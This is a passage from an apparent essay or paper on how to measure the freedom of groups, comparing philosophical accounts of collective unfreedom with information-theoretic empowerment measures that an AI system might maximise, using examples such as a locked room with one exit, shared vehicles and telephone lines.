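Schmidt's own solution keeps individualism but changes the account of individual freedom. It draws on republicanism, the theory that people are unfree when someone else has power over them that they do not control, even if that person never uses that power. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave can do many things, but only as long as the master allows it. Philip Pettit, whose version Schmidt follows, calls this relation domination.

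In the locked room, any prisoner can take away nearly all the freedom of the other nine by walking out. The prisoners therefore dominate one another, and each is less free than in the room that everyone can leave. The sum of their individual freedom is lower too, so Schmidt can rank the locked room below the other without a separate measure of the group's freedom.

How much less free a person is depends on how many options others could remove, how easily they could remove them, and how much control the person has over that power. Schmidt's example of adequate control involves a friend who can drop in at your home. You can keep the door shut, ask the friend to leave, or rely on the police to act afterwards. Once the prisoners' door has shut, nobody inside can reopen it or reach the person who left, so they have no remedy afterwards. A prisoner who fears being shut in can act beforehand by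 leaving first, but that would imprison the other nine for ever, and Schmidt argues that control which requires this is poor control. Leaving first would also mean using the very power that the prisoner is trying to escape.

The account handles the telephone case well. Each caller uses one line out of a hundred, so shutting anyone out would take a hundred callers acting together, which subscribers hardly ever arrange. Nobody could call at all without the network, so it adds many options and very little domination. The account also handles Just Sentence, because the others' power over you is what counts there, regardless of your own exit.

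However, either domination or the overcount can occur without the other. Suppose the ten prisoners agree unanimously to draw lots, and the door will open only for the winner. No prisoner can now shut the others in at will, but one still leaves and nine still stay for good, so the conflict over the exit is unchanged. Or suppose the door lets everyone out, but Ben has a remote control that can lock it. If he is never going to use it, all 1,024 patterns of leaving and staying can happen, so there is no overcount, but he could still lock the other nine in at will.

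The shared vehicles show the difference between domination and the overcount even more clearly. When Ann takes the car for an afternoon, nine people lose one option for a few hours and keep the boat. On Schmidt's account, this would presumably involve little domination, and even less if they had a booking system. Yet 9.06 of the 15.85 bits in the sum are excess. The overcount can be large when many people each stand to lose a little, although the correction for domination is largest when one person can take nearly everything from the others.

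Schmidt accepts a similar limit in the case of workers. One worker who opens a shop does not usually prevent all the others from leaving the working class, and workers have more to fear from their employers than from one another. Schmidt therefore argues that workers are unfree because, in a very unequal society, people who try to rise depend on admissions officers, scholarship funds and recruiters, and little forces any of these to decide on merit. Kandiyali (2022), in *Should socialists be republicans?*, argues that conceptions of freedom other than the republican one can also identify what is wrong with workers' lack of access to the means of production and their dependence on the market.

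Liberals have a more basic objection, which is that republicans have not justified departing from the negative definition of freedom, on which only prevention by others makes a person unfree. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, says that he and Kramer both made this criticism. Liberals can account for dangerous power by the probability that someone will use it. In Cohen's room that probability is zero, so they find no loss of freedom. Schmidt replies that dependence on another person's will is a complaint in its own right, and that its size does not vary with that probability. Cohen's example cannot settle the dispute, because each side interprets it using its own definition of freedom.

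### Where a correction would go

The table applies each view to ten people who are not going to leave.

| View | Room with one exit | Room everyone can leave | What to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | Each is free to leave, but the group is unfree | Each is free, and so is the group | The total, with a figure for the group |
| Carter | Each is free | Each is free | Individual figures, but only if someone might take the key |
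| Kramer | Each is free, but leaving is worth less | Each is free | Individual figures, for the quality of options |
| Hindriks | Each is free, and the group is unfree only if it can decide as one | Each is free | Nothing for strangers; a separate figure for organised groups |
| Schmidt | Each is less free because of the others' power | Each is free | Individual figures, for domination |

Gray's telephone speaks for leaving both the sum and the individual figures alone, at least where supply keeps up with demand.

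Cohen's answer conflicts with Heitzig and Potham's axiom P0 because it adds a figure for the group. Kramer's and Schmidt's answers are compatible with the axiom, which allows Ann's own figure to depend on the other nine people. A designer who wants to keep individualism can therefore still repair the ranking by changing the measure of individual power, though neither Kramer nor Schmidt gives a formula for the change.

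Leaving the sum uncorrected is easier to defend for a philosopher than for the designer of an AI system. Cohen stipulates that nobody will try to leave, and the case for seeing no difference between the rooms depends on that stipulation. A system that decides which door to install must choose before anyone knows who will want to leave. If it relied on the uncorrected sum, it would install the door that lets only one person out whenever that door was a dollar cheaper.

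## Counting what the group can bring about together

The most direct correction replaces the sum with one figure for the whole group, the simplest being the joint count. A system that maximised it would pay extra for a door that lets everyone out, and it would give ten people bicycles rather than one car and one boat to share. But the joint count ignores probability, so a combination that succeeds only half the time counts as much as one that is certain.

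### The group as a single agent

Joint-action empowerment does allow for chance. It treats the group as one agent that chooses everyone's actions. Write A₁, …, Aₙ for the actions of n people and S for the state that follows. Then

Joint-action empowerment = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S)

where I is the same difference of entropies as for one person. The maximum runs over all probability distributions on combinations of actions, including those in which one person's action depends on another's. The group can pick one of the ten at random to go for the key while the other nine hold back, which ten people choosing separately cannot arrange.

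Van der Heiden and colleagues call this "joint empowerment", but *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the same term for the plain sum.

When every combination of actions has one certain result, joint-action empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results. It equals the joint count if the result records which option each person got. Chance lowers joint-action empowerment. Suppose the lock jams one time in ten, and the person who tried to leave then stays inside with the rest. All 11 results can still happen, so the joint count stays at 3.46 bits, but joint-action empowerment falls to 2.99 bits.

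The figure also depends on what counts as a result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define one person's empowerment over the whole course of events instead of the final state. When results are certain, this gives the logarithm of the number of histories an observer could tell apart. Suppose one person can leave the locked room at noon, at one o'clock or at two. The group then has 31 possible histories but still only 11 final states, so its figure is 4.95 bits if histories are counted and 3.46 bits if final states are counted. A designer has to decide whether it matters when people leave as well as who leaves.

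The group's figure is never lower than any one member's, as van der Heiden and colleagues point out, because the group can do whatever Ann can do. But the sum of the members' figures can be larger than the group's, as in the locked room, or smaller, as at the heavy door.

### Tests with teams of artificial agents

Van der Heiden and colleagues wanted artificial agents that react to their partners instead of relying on habits from training. They were not trying to correct an overcount. Their first idea was to reward agents when one agent's action could strongly influence what another did next. This requires calculating a value for every pair of agents, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size. They introduced joint-action empowerment as a substitute that takes less computation, and added it to the task reward.

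In one test, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. They shared one reward, and nobody assigned them landmarks. With a standard training method, they succeeded in 80.5% of episodes and had a collision rate of 53.3%. Adding joint-action empowerment raised the success rate to 95.9% and cut the collision rate to 13.3%. The pairwise reward helped less, with 89.9% success and a 43.3% collision rate. In one episode, an agent skipped the nearest landmark and went to one further from its partner. The researchers explain that agents close together have little room to manoeuvre, which lowers the group's empowerment.

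In another test, three simulated cars shared a road. Joint-action empowerment cut the collision rate from 12.7% to 5.6% at junctions and from 31.9% to 12.4% among obstacles.

So a group figure can help a team whose members all want the same thing. But the agents had no competing interests, since none gained by getting a landmark that another wanted. The researchers also trained no agents on a sum, so the tests cannot show whether the group figure leads to better choices than the sum does.

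In their next paper, *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation* (2022), van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues dropped the group figure and tested only the pairwise reward, on tasks in which one agent sends signals to guide another. In the easiest task, the guided agent ended up almost twice as far from its target as with standard training, but in the hardest, its rate of hitting obstacles fell from 60% to 27%.

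### Several senders and one result

A single total hides how much of it each person can have. Communication engineers face this problem when many mobile phones send to one base station, an arrangement they call a multiple-access channel. They describe it by its capacity region, which is the set of combinations of rates, in bits per use, at which all the senders can get their messages through at the same time. For two senders who act independently, with actions X₁ and X₂ and a result Y, the limits are

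R₁ ≤ I(X₁; Y | X₂)

R₂ ≤ I(X₂; Y | X₁)

R₁ + R₂ ≤ I(X₁, X₂; Y)

The first line limits Ann to the information her action carries to someone who already knows what Ben did. The second line does the same for Ben, and the third limits their total to the information both actions carry together. Summing individual empowerments in effect adds the first two limits and leaves out the third.

Each way of mixing actions gives its own set of limits, and the senders can also switch between mixes. *Playing Games with Multiple Access Channels* (Leditzky, Alhejji and colleagues, 2019) credits Ahlswede and Liao with proving in the early 1970s that mixing and switching together yield the whole region.

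The standard example is the binary adder, Y = X₁ + X₂. Ann and Ben each press a button or leave it alone, and a display shows how many pressed (0, 1 or 2). The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Examples of MACs. Maximal Pe and zero-error capacity* give the main steps.

1. If the receiver knows what Ben did, the display reveals what Ann did, so she can send 1 bit. The same holds for Ben, and the sum is 2 bits.
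2. If both press independently half the time, the display shows 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time. The entropy of those readings is 1.5 bits, and no other independent behaviour gives more.
3. If Ann and Ben coordinate, they can make the three readings equally likely, which gives log2 3 = 1.585 bits. For example, they can agree that Ann never presses alone. Each of the three remaining combinations produces a different reading.

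The two-person locked room also has a sum of 2 bits and a joint count of 1.585 bits, but there the joint count is lower because one combination of options cannot happen. At the adder, all four combinations of button presses can happen, but two of them give the same reading.

Ann and Ben can divide the 1.5 bits in different ways. Suppose Ben sends a full bit each turn by pressing or not pressing. Ann then loses half of her signals, because a reading of 1 doesn't show which of them pressed. She can still send half a bit per turn if she spreads her message over many turns with enough repetition to make up for the losses. Once the receiver has worked out her message, they can subtract her presses from the readings to recover Ben's. If Ann and Ben exchange roles for part of the time, they can reach any division from 1 bit for Ben and half a bit for Ann to the reverse.

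This method needs many turns, so 1.5 bits overstates what two uncoordinated people can reliably do in a single turn. The coordinated figure applies even to a single turn, because the pair can produce any of the three readings with certainty.

### What coordination adds

*Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) uses multiple-access channels to study agents that share an environment. It compares total capacity with joint capacity. Total capacity is the most information that the agents can send together if they act independently. Joint capacity allows their actions to depend on one another, so it is the same as joint-action empowerment.

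The table gives both figures for Ann and Ben in five situations. Capdepuy and colleagues analysed channels equivalent to the first four. The sum adds the control Ann would have if Ben did whatever left her the most control to the control Ben would have if Ann did the same for him.

| Situation | Sum (bits) | Acting independently | Coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each owns a bicycle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
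| A staircase light has a switch at each end | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A display shows how many of them pressed a button | 2 | 1.5 | 1.58 |
| They vote on the heating, and a coin settles a tie | 0.64 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One can leave the locked room, and chance decides if both try | 2 | 1.44 | 1.58 |

Coordination adds nothing for the bicycles or the staircase light. It doubles the figure in the vote, because two people who vote together always decide the result, whereas a coin decides half of the time when they vote independently. Capdepuy and colleagues sampled many channels with two agents, two actions per agent and four results, and coordination at most doubled the capacity. They also searched channels of other sizes and found no exception, but they did not prove a general limit.

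Capdepuy and colleagues had expected the gain from coordination to be no larger than the amount of coordination, measured by how much information one agent's action gives about the other's. This was true for most of the sampled channels. For the adder, however, the best coordinated behaviour requires 0.082 bits of such information and gains 0.085 bits. They could not fully explain the difference.

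They also proved that if Ann and Ben coordinate by following a shared plan that the receiver already knows, the receiver can learn no more from the result than the total capacity, which is 1.5 bits at the adder. The rest of the 1.585 bits, which is the gain from coordinating, comes from the plan. If somebody else writes the plan, that part of the group's power arguably belongs to the writer.

Capdepuy and colleagues showed the same effects in a small spatial experiment with two agents on a line of cells. Each agent could step left, step right or stay, but they could not share a cell. If both stepped towards the same empty cell, one of them, chosen at random, got it. The table adds the sum of the individual figures to their results.

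| Starting positions | Sum (bits) | Acting independently | Coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to each other | 3.17 | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| One empty cell between them | 3.17 | 2.92 | 3 |
| Two empty cells between them | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

Each agent can reach three cells if the other makes room, so the sum is the same at every distance. The coordinated figures correspond to six, eight and nine possible pairs of positions. Without the option of staying still, both capacities were 2 bits at all three distances, so whether coordination matters can depend on whether one action is available.

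### When people care only about their own outcome

In a multiple-access channel, one receiver gets the whole result, but people often care mainly about their own part of it. Ann and Ben, for example, each want to control their own exit from the room. Each person in effect sends a message to their own future, and other people's actions interfere with it. Engineers call this arrangement, with a separate receiver for each sender, an interference channel.

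Much less is known about these channels. Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Stability of Treating Interference as Noise*, note that the capacity region remains unknown in general, even for two users. A common shortcut is to treat interference as noise, so each receiver decodes its own sender's message as if the other signals were random disturbance. Qu and colleagues prove that this gives the highest possible total when the links are almost separate. They start from noisy links that do not interfere and calculate a level of interference below which the guarantee holds. Such links are more like ten cyclists who occasionally hold one another up than ten people who need the same key.

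*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, from April 2026, uses this shortcut to define empowerment for agents that affect one another. An agent's empowerment is the information that its actions carry into its own future state, with everyone else's actions treated as noise. The noise depends on how the others act, so the researchers look for a Nash equilibrium.

Their procedure updates the agents one at a time. Each agent puts most of its limited effort into the movements that show up most clearly above the noise. This changes the noise for the others, so they update in turn, and the process repeats until little changes. To keep the calculation manageable, the procedure uses a linear approximation of how small actions affect later states.

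Suppose likewise that each of the ten people in the locked room chooses how often to reach for the key so as to maximise their own empowerment, given what the others do, and that one of those who reach for it gets it at random. In the equilibrium where all ten behave alike, each reaches about 38% of the time and has 0.15 bits of empowerment.

| How the designer assesses the ten people | Bits |
|---|---|
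| One at a time, with the others holding back, then added up | 10 |
| As one agent that chooses everyone's actions | 3.46 |
| Together, but each reaches independently and equally often | 2.84 |
| One at a time, with the others as noise in equilibrium, then added up | 1.51 |

The bottom figure cannot include the overcount, because it measures everyone against the same independent behaviour, but it leaves out what people could do by coordinating. At the heavy door, the total is 0.48 bits in the equilibrium where both people sometimes push, compared with 1 bit when they cooperate.

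In experiments with two pendulums linked by an elastic cord, each agent pursued its own empowerment. When one pendulum was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and restrict the weaker one through the cord.

The 125 agents in the simulated flock tend to turn the same way as their neighbours. When they had no other objective, nearly all of them ended up heading in one direction, and their average empowerment over their own heading fell. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock formed two streams moving in opposite directions, without being programmed to, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

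In a version with 100 agents, 99 maximised the empowerment of one leader, and the leader's empowerment rose. The others lined up with one another while the leader moved against them. The researchers say the group sacrificed its own freedom of direction for the leader's.

### Who gets to choose

Joint-action empowerment does not show whether a group shares its power or one member holds it all. Suppose Ann alone decides who leaves the locked room, if anyone, and the other nine have to comply. She can choose among 11 outcomes, which gives her 3.46 bits, and the others have zero. The group's figure is also 3.46 bits, the same as when all ten can reach the key. The formula treats everyone's actions as one combined input, so it makes no difference whose action determines the result.

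The bicycles give the same result. If Ann decides every morning who rides and who stays at home, all 1,024 patterns remain possible and the group still has 10 bits, although Ann now controls all 10.

A system that maximised the group figure could even concentrate power. Suppose it can scrap the ten bicycles and use the money to let Ann choose among 2,048 holidays, while the other nine people get nothing. It would do so, because the group's figure would rise from 10 bits to 11.

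The plain sum would also favour Ann's holidays, since it counts a bit the same whoever has it. But it does distinguish the two versions of the locked room, giving 10 bits when everyone can reach the key and 3.46 bits when Ann decides for everyone. Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse total distinguishes them too, at −2.32 and −3.18. A group figure is worse than the sum in this respect, because it removes the overcount but also loses all information about who has the options.

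The group figure gives some protection against the AI system taking decisions away from people. If the system decides who leaves the room regardless of what the people do, their actions carry no information about the result and the figure falls to zero. A system that maximised joint-action empowerment would therefore have an incentive to leave decisions to people, but the incentive would be the same whichever people made them.

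A capacity region preserves the distinction. If Ann works both buttons of the adder, she can have up to 1.585 bits and Ben always has none. If each works one button independently, they can have up to 1 bit each and up to 1.5 bits in total. A system cannot maximise a region, though, because a region is a set of possible divisions rather than a single number. If one arrangement allows more for Ann and another more for Ben, the system needs a further rule to choose between them. A designer could instead divide the group's figure among its members, but that also requires a rule.

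### Coordination that people may not have

The ten people in the locked room can achieve 3.46 bits together only if they can act on a common plan. If each reaches for the key independently and equally often, they can achieve at most 2.84 bits, which happens when each reaches about one time in eight. Nobody leaves most of the time if they reach less often than that, while reaching more often makes several people go for the key at once, so chance decides more of the outcomes.

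A system that maximised the coordinated figure would have no reason to help people coordinate. Suppose the ten cannot hear one another and the system could install an intercom. The intercom would leave joint-action empowerment at 3.46 bits, because the formula already assumes that the group can act as one. A system that used the independent figure would count the intercom as a gain of up to 0.62 bits. Using the coordinated figure for people who cannot coordinate therefore hides a problem that the system could often fix easily.

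Van der Heiden and colleagues could assume that their agents would coordinate because they trained them together. During training, the programs had access to every agent's observations, though afterwards each agent acted on its own. People who share a building or a road have seldom trained together this way.

Even a group that can talk may not agree. The agents in those tests shared one reward, whereas ten people who all want to leave the room disagree about which one of them gets to leave. Joint-action empowerment measures how many results the group could produce if its members agreed, regardless of how hard it is to agree.

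The figure can also depend on what the members of a group share beforehand. Leditzky and colleagues constructed a channel around a puzzle that two senders must solve without talking to each other. The receiver gets both messages intact if the senders solve it and a random result if they fail. In one puzzle, one sender fills in a row of a three-by-three grid and the other fills in a column, under rules they cannot always satisfy by ordinary means, which limits their total to at most 3.137 bits. If they share entangled quantum particles, they can solve the puzzle every time and reach 3.170 bits. The channel is the same in both cases, so describing the physical environment alone is not enough to determine how much a group can do.

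### The cost of calculating it

Each additional person multiplies the number of joint actions. Ten people with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and thirty people with four actions each have more than a billion billion. The standard algorithm for channel capacity goes through every joint action, which limits it to small groups or very simple choices. A formula can sometimes replace this enumeration, as it does for people who share one car and one boat, but a designer cannot expect to find one for a busy office.

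Van der Heiden and colleagues avoid the list by training neural networks to estimate the figure. One network generates joint actions, and another predicts which joint action was taken from the states before and after it. More accurate predictions mean that the resulting states carry more information about the actions. The researchers report that the computation this method needs grows in proportion to the number of agents, while the computation for the pairwise reward grows with the square of that number. However, the estimate is only a lower bound on the true figure, and it can be much too low if the predictions are poor. They tested the group figure with three agents.

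Calculating what people can do is harder when they act independently than when one agent chooses everyone's actions, even though independence leaves them fewer ways to behave. With one agent choosing, an algorithm can keep improving the distribution step by step without getting stuck below the maximum. With independent actions it can get stuck, because there may be several distributions that no small change would improve.

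Leditzky and colleagues prove that this difficulty arises even with two senders. Deciding whether a given pair of rates lies in the capacity region is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as finding a workable timetable for a large school. The proof applies when the answer must be accurate to within a margin that shrinks with the cube of the number of possible results. It does not rule out an efficient way to compute rougher approximations, which they say engineers need.

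Treating other people as noise takes much less computation. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, the work in each round of updates grows with the square of the number of agents, because the procedure considers how each agent affects every other. The researchers found that most of these effects in the flock were negligible. The average influence between the most distant agents was less than a billionth of that between the nearest ones, so the procedure could skip most pairs. The method saves computation by never examining combinations of actions, so it misses what people could achieve by agreeing on a combination.

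## Discounting each person's options for what others may do

Joint-action empowerment gives one figure for the whole group, so it doesn't show who has the power. Two other corrections adjust each person's figure before summing. In one, an option counts only if nobody else can block it. In the other, an option counts in proportion to the chance that it will be open when the person wants it. Both are calculated one person at a time, so the designer doesn't have to list the group's combinations of actions, and both are compatible with Heitzig and Potham's individualism.

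### Options that nobody else can block

A guaranteed option is an outcome that a person can bring about whatever the others do. Each of the ten cyclists has two, riding and staying at home. In the locked room, Ann can be sure of staying, because she only has to leave the key alone. She cannot be sure of leaving, because someone else may reach the key first. She therefore has one guaranteed option, which is log2 1 = 0 bits, and the sum for the ten people falls from 10 bits to 0. (A person who cannot guarantee any option on the list, such as a user of the shared light switch, also gets 0 bits.)

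Options that people can guarantee, whatever others do, never conflict. Suppose Ann can guarantee one outcome and Ben can guarantee another. If each takes the action that guarantees their own outcome, both outcomes happen, because neither person can prevent the other's.

Social choice theorists express this with effectivity functions. For each group of people and each set of outcomes, an effectivity function records whether the group can force the final outcome into that set. Moulin and Peleg (1982), in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, used these functions to describe voting in committees, and Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, applied them to legal rights. An effectivity function is superadditive if, whenever two groups with no members in common can each force the outcome into some set, together they can force it into the overlap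 of the two sets. The overlap cannot be empty, because some outcome has to happen, so the argument about Ann and Ben extends to groups.

In one of Peleg's examples, two people can each wear either a white shirt or a blue shirt of their own. Each can guarantee the colour of their own shirt, so each has 1 bit. All four combinations can happen, so the joint count is 2 bits, the same as the sum. If the second person chooses after seeing the first person's shirt, the second can also make sure that the colours match, which neither can do when they choose at the same time.

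Peleg also proves that a procedure can give every group exactly the powers specified for it if and only if those powers meet two conditions. They must be superadditive, and any group that can force the outcome into one set must also be able to force it into every set containing that one. A constitution therefore cannot guarantee each of ten prisoners the right to use the only exit, although it can give each of ten people the right to ride their own bicycle.

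A related fact from Wang's *Beyond Ability* (2026) explains why guaranteed options cannot be counted twice. Wang says that a group has full control over a statement if it can make the statement true and can also make it false. If Ann has full control over whether the car leaves the garage, the other nine people can neither make it leave nor keep it there, even if they all act together. So only one person can have a guaranteed bit from the choice of whether the car leaves.

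### A lower and an upper bound on the joint count

Guaranteed options never conflict, so their sum is a lower bound on the joint count. On the generous assessment, which assumes that the others stand aside or help where needed, the sum is an upper bound for the reason given earlier. Proving the lower bound takes three steps.

1. Let gᵢ be the number of options that person i can guarantee, or 1 if there are none. Let kᵢ be the number on the person's full list, as before.
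2. Choose one guaranteed option for each person who has any. If they all take the actions that secure these options, all the chosen options happen. There are therefore at least g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ feasible combinations.
3. Taking logarithms gives the lower bound, and together with the upper bound this makes

sum of log2 gᵢ ≤ joint count ≤ sum of log2 kᵢ

In the locked room, this is 0 ≤ 3.46 ≤ 10. The table gives the three figures for several of the earlier examples.

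| Situation | Sum of guaranteed bits | Joint count | Sum on the generous assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people each own a bicycle | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten people share one car and one boat | 0 | 6.79 | 15.85 |
| Ten people are in the locked room | 0 | 3.46 | 10 |
| Ten people share one light switch | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Two people must push a heavy door together | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann and Ben share a car for a weekend | 0 | 2.81 | 3.17 |
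| Ann and Ben share it by a fixed rota | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bounds are much easier to calculate than the joint count when the group is large, because a designer needs only two assessments per person instead of a list of everyone's joint actions. If the bounds are equal, as they are for the bicycles, they give the exact joint count, and the options are independent. If they are far apart, people's options depend on one another, but the bounds don't show how serious any conflict is, or even whether people get in each other's way or need each other's help.

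### What a strict guarantee leaves out

The strict count leaves out most of the options that people rely on in ordinary life. In a telephone network with 1,000 subscribers and 100 lines, no subscriber is guaranteed a call, because 100 other people could be using all the lines. The network therefore adds 0 bits, however rarely it is busy, and a system that maximised guaranteed bits would gain nothing by building it. Seats on buses, tables in cafés and books in public libraries would add nothing either.

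The strict count also excludes any option that needs another person's consent. Peleg discusses an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard in which Angelina can stay single, marry Edwin or marry a judge. She can guarantee only that she stays single, and each man can guarantee only that he does not marry her, so all three have 0 guaranteed bits. On the generous assessment, Angelina has three options and each man has two, so the sum is 3.58 bits. The joint count is 1.58 bits because only three outcomes are possible. The strict count treats the need for consent as a complete loss of power, although few people would want to marry under a rule that let one side decide.

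A person who scores zero may also still have a veto. Ann cannot make herself leave the locked room, but she can make sure that she does not leave, which Wang calls adverse determination. In the earlier coin game, matching pennies, neither player can force the coins to match or to differ, which Wang calls full inability. All three score zero, although Ann has control over her own exit that neither player has over the match.

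*A new approach to procedural freedom in game forms* gives some credit for vetoes, because it considers both the outcomes a person can determine and those the person can exclude. Edwin can exclude one of the three outcomes in Gibbard's example, though he cannot determine any of them.

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting*, Bervoets (2009) ranks situations by how few outcomes a person can leave open. If Ann leaves the key alone in the locked room, ten of the 11 group outcomes remain possible. If the door lets everyone out, her choice leaves 512 of the 1,024 patterns, so the locked room ranks higher for predictability. Bervoets does not claim that freedom is only predictability, and this example shows why predictability cannot replace a count of options.

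A system that maximised guaranteed bits would also have a reason to turn shared options into private ones. It could give Ann the only key and stop anyone else from using it. Her choice of whether to leave would then be guaranteed, so the sum of guaranteed bits would rise from 0 to 1. The joint count would fall from 3.46 bits to 1, because only two combinations would remain. Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse total would also rise if it used guaranteed bits, because Ann's figure would go up and nobody else's would go down.

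The same incentive applies to the telephone network. If the system considers only the next ten minutes, it can gain 100 bits by reserving each line for one subscriber, which leaves the other 900 unable to call. If it considers the next 100 minutes, it can do better by giving every subscriber a reserved ten-minute slot. All 1,000 could then choose whether to call, but not when. The period over which the system counts options therefore determines whether the correction leads to exclusion or to a fair rota.

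### Requiring that enough people can act together

A less demanding rule counts an option if everyone who has it could use it at the same time. In *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, Schmidt calls the corresponding view of freedom the Compossibility Response, because options are compossible when everyone concerned can use them together. Under this rule, staying in the locked room counts but leaving does not, so each person has one option and the sum is 0 bits. If the door lets everyone out, both options count and the sum is 10 bits.

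The compossibility rule differs from the guarantee when someone could interfere but does not have to. In the earlier example where Ben can lock an open door by remote control, all ten people could leave together, so the compossibility rule still gives 10 bits. Only Ben can guarantee that he leaves, so the guaranteed bits add up to 1.

The compossibility rule still overcounts in some cases because it tests one option at a time. Ten people who share a light switch can all have the room lit or all have it dark. Both options pass the test, so the sum is 10 bits, although the joint count is 1 bit. To avoid this error, the rule would have to check mixtures, such as Ann having light while Ben has darkness, and checking all of them would mean listing the joint feasible set again.

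The telephone network also fails the test, which is why Gray's example counts against the rule as an account of freedom. Schmidt mentions a weaker version, which requires only that a certain proportion or number of the others can also act. For example, a designer could count an option if at least a tenth of the group can use it at once. With 100 lines for 1,000 subscribers, calling just meets this threshold, so each subscriber has 1 bit and the sum is 1,000 bits.

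But if one line breaks, only 99 subscribers can call at once. Calling then fails the test and the sum drops from 1,000 bits to 0, although most subscribers would never notice the fault. A system that used this rule would give very high priority to keeping the hundredth line working and would gain nothing by adding another. Replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual scale would remove the sudden drop, but the designer would need some basis for the scale.

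No single share suits every case either. A tenth may be enough for a telephone network on an ordinary day, but it is too little after an earthquake. A tenth is also the share of people who can leave the locked room, so a one-tenth rule gives the full 10 bits there, without any discount. The weaker rule can therefore exceed the joint count, which the sum of guaranteed bits never does. To choose a sensible share, the designer has to know how many people are likely to want the option at the same time.

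### Weighting options by the chance of success

The second correction uses that information directly. In *Freedom, Power, and Success*, Braham (2004) measures a person's freedom to do a particular thing on a scale from 0 to 1, as a conditional form of success. Nicolas Côté extends the idea to a whole set of options, as *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) explains. Côté treats an option as partly accessible if the person might fail to get it, and weights it by the chance of success if the person tries. The size of the set is the sum of these weights, so one certain option and two with an even chance each count as two options.

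Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power has the same structure. For each of Ann's possible goals, it estimates her chance of success if she pursues that goal, averaged over the goals the other people might have. It then raises each chance to the power ζ, adds the results and takes the logarithm of the sum. With ζ = 1, this is the logarithm of Côté's total.

Suppose everyone in the locked room has two possible goals, to leave and to stay, and each is equally likely. Everyone who wants to leave goes for the key, and one of them gets it at random. If n people each want to leave with probability p, then

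chance of leaving for someone who wants to = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / (np)

The top of the fraction is the chance that at least one person wants to leave, which is also the expected number who get out. The bottom is the expected number who want to leave. With ten people and p = 1/2, the fraction is (1 − 1/1,024) / 5, or about 0.20.

Someone who wants to stay always succeeds, so staying counts as one full option. With ζ = 1, leaving counts as 0.20 of an option, so each person has log2 1.20 = 0.26 bits and the sum over all ten people is 2.63 bits. With ζ = 2, leaving counts as only 0.04 of an option, and the sum is 0.56 bits. Both sums are below the joint count of 3.46 bits, but this result depends on how many people are likely to want to leave.

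| Chance that each person wants to leave | Chance of success for someone who does | Sum, ζ = 1 | Sum, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost zero | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 7.24 | 5.10 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.63 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 1.38 | 0.14 |

The joint count is 3.46 bits in every row. The weighted sum exceeds it if each person wants to leave less than about 36% of the time with ζ = 1, or about 16% with ζ = 2. The weighted sum is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the joint count. It measures how well people are likely to do when they pursue their goals, and it can be high even when many combinations of options are impossible.

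With a very large ζ, only options that are certain to succeed matter, so the result approaches a count of guaranteed options. The difference is that Heitzig and Potham's options are certain only if other people behave as the model expects, while a guaranteed option succeeds whatever they do. In choosing ζ, the designer therefore also decides how much competition lowers the measure.

A high ζ can favour a fixed privilege over a fair lottery. Suppose Ann gets the key whenever she wants it, and the others draw lots when she does not. Ann then has 1 bit, and anyone else who wants to leave has an 11% chance. With ζ = 1, the sum falls from 2.63 bits to 2.37. With ζ = 2, it rises from 0.56 to 1.16, because one certain exit counts for more than many small chances. Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse total, with ξ = 1, also rises, from −3.27 to −3.23, so a system using the value of ζ they recommend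 would have a reason to favour Ann.

### Shared vehicles when others may want them

The weighting reverses the preference for one car and one boat over ten bicycles. Suppose each of the ten people is equally likely to want to stay at home, drive or sail. If several want the same vehicle, one gets it at random and the rest stay at home. By the same formula, someone who wants to drive or sail succeeds with probability [1 − (2/3)¹⁰] / (10/3), or 0.29.

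| How the designer assesses each person | One car and one boat | Ten bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| The others leave the vehicles free | 15.85 | 10 |
| Average over others' goals, ζ = 1 | 6.69 | 10 |
| Average over others' goals, ζ = 2 | 2.31 | 10 |
| Guaranteed options only | 0 | 10 |
| Joint count, for comparison | 6.79 | 10 |

A system that maximised either weighted sum would now provide the bicycles. So would one that maximised the inequality-averse total, since everyone's figure is higher with them. With ζ = 1, the weighted sum for the shared vehicles is close to their joint count, but the varying sums for the locked room show that this is a coincidence.

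Sharing the car and the boat still ranks higher for small groups. With ζ = 1, the weighted sum ranks it higher for groups of up to five people, while the joint count does so for up to four. With ζ = 2, sharing ranks higher only for one or two people, because even moderate competition makes the vehicles too unreliable.

Sharing also ranks higher in a group of ten if demand is low. If each person wants the car and the boat 5% of the time each, someone who wants either one gets it 80% of the time. With ζ = 1, the sum is 13.8 bits, compared with 10 for the bicycles. Sharing ranks higher as long as each person wants each vehicle less than about 17% of the time. With ζ = 2, the limit is about 8%. This seems reasonable, because people who seldom travel lose little by sharing. The joint count favours the bicycles in all these cases because it doesn't depend on how often people want to travel.

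### Where the estimate of demand comes from

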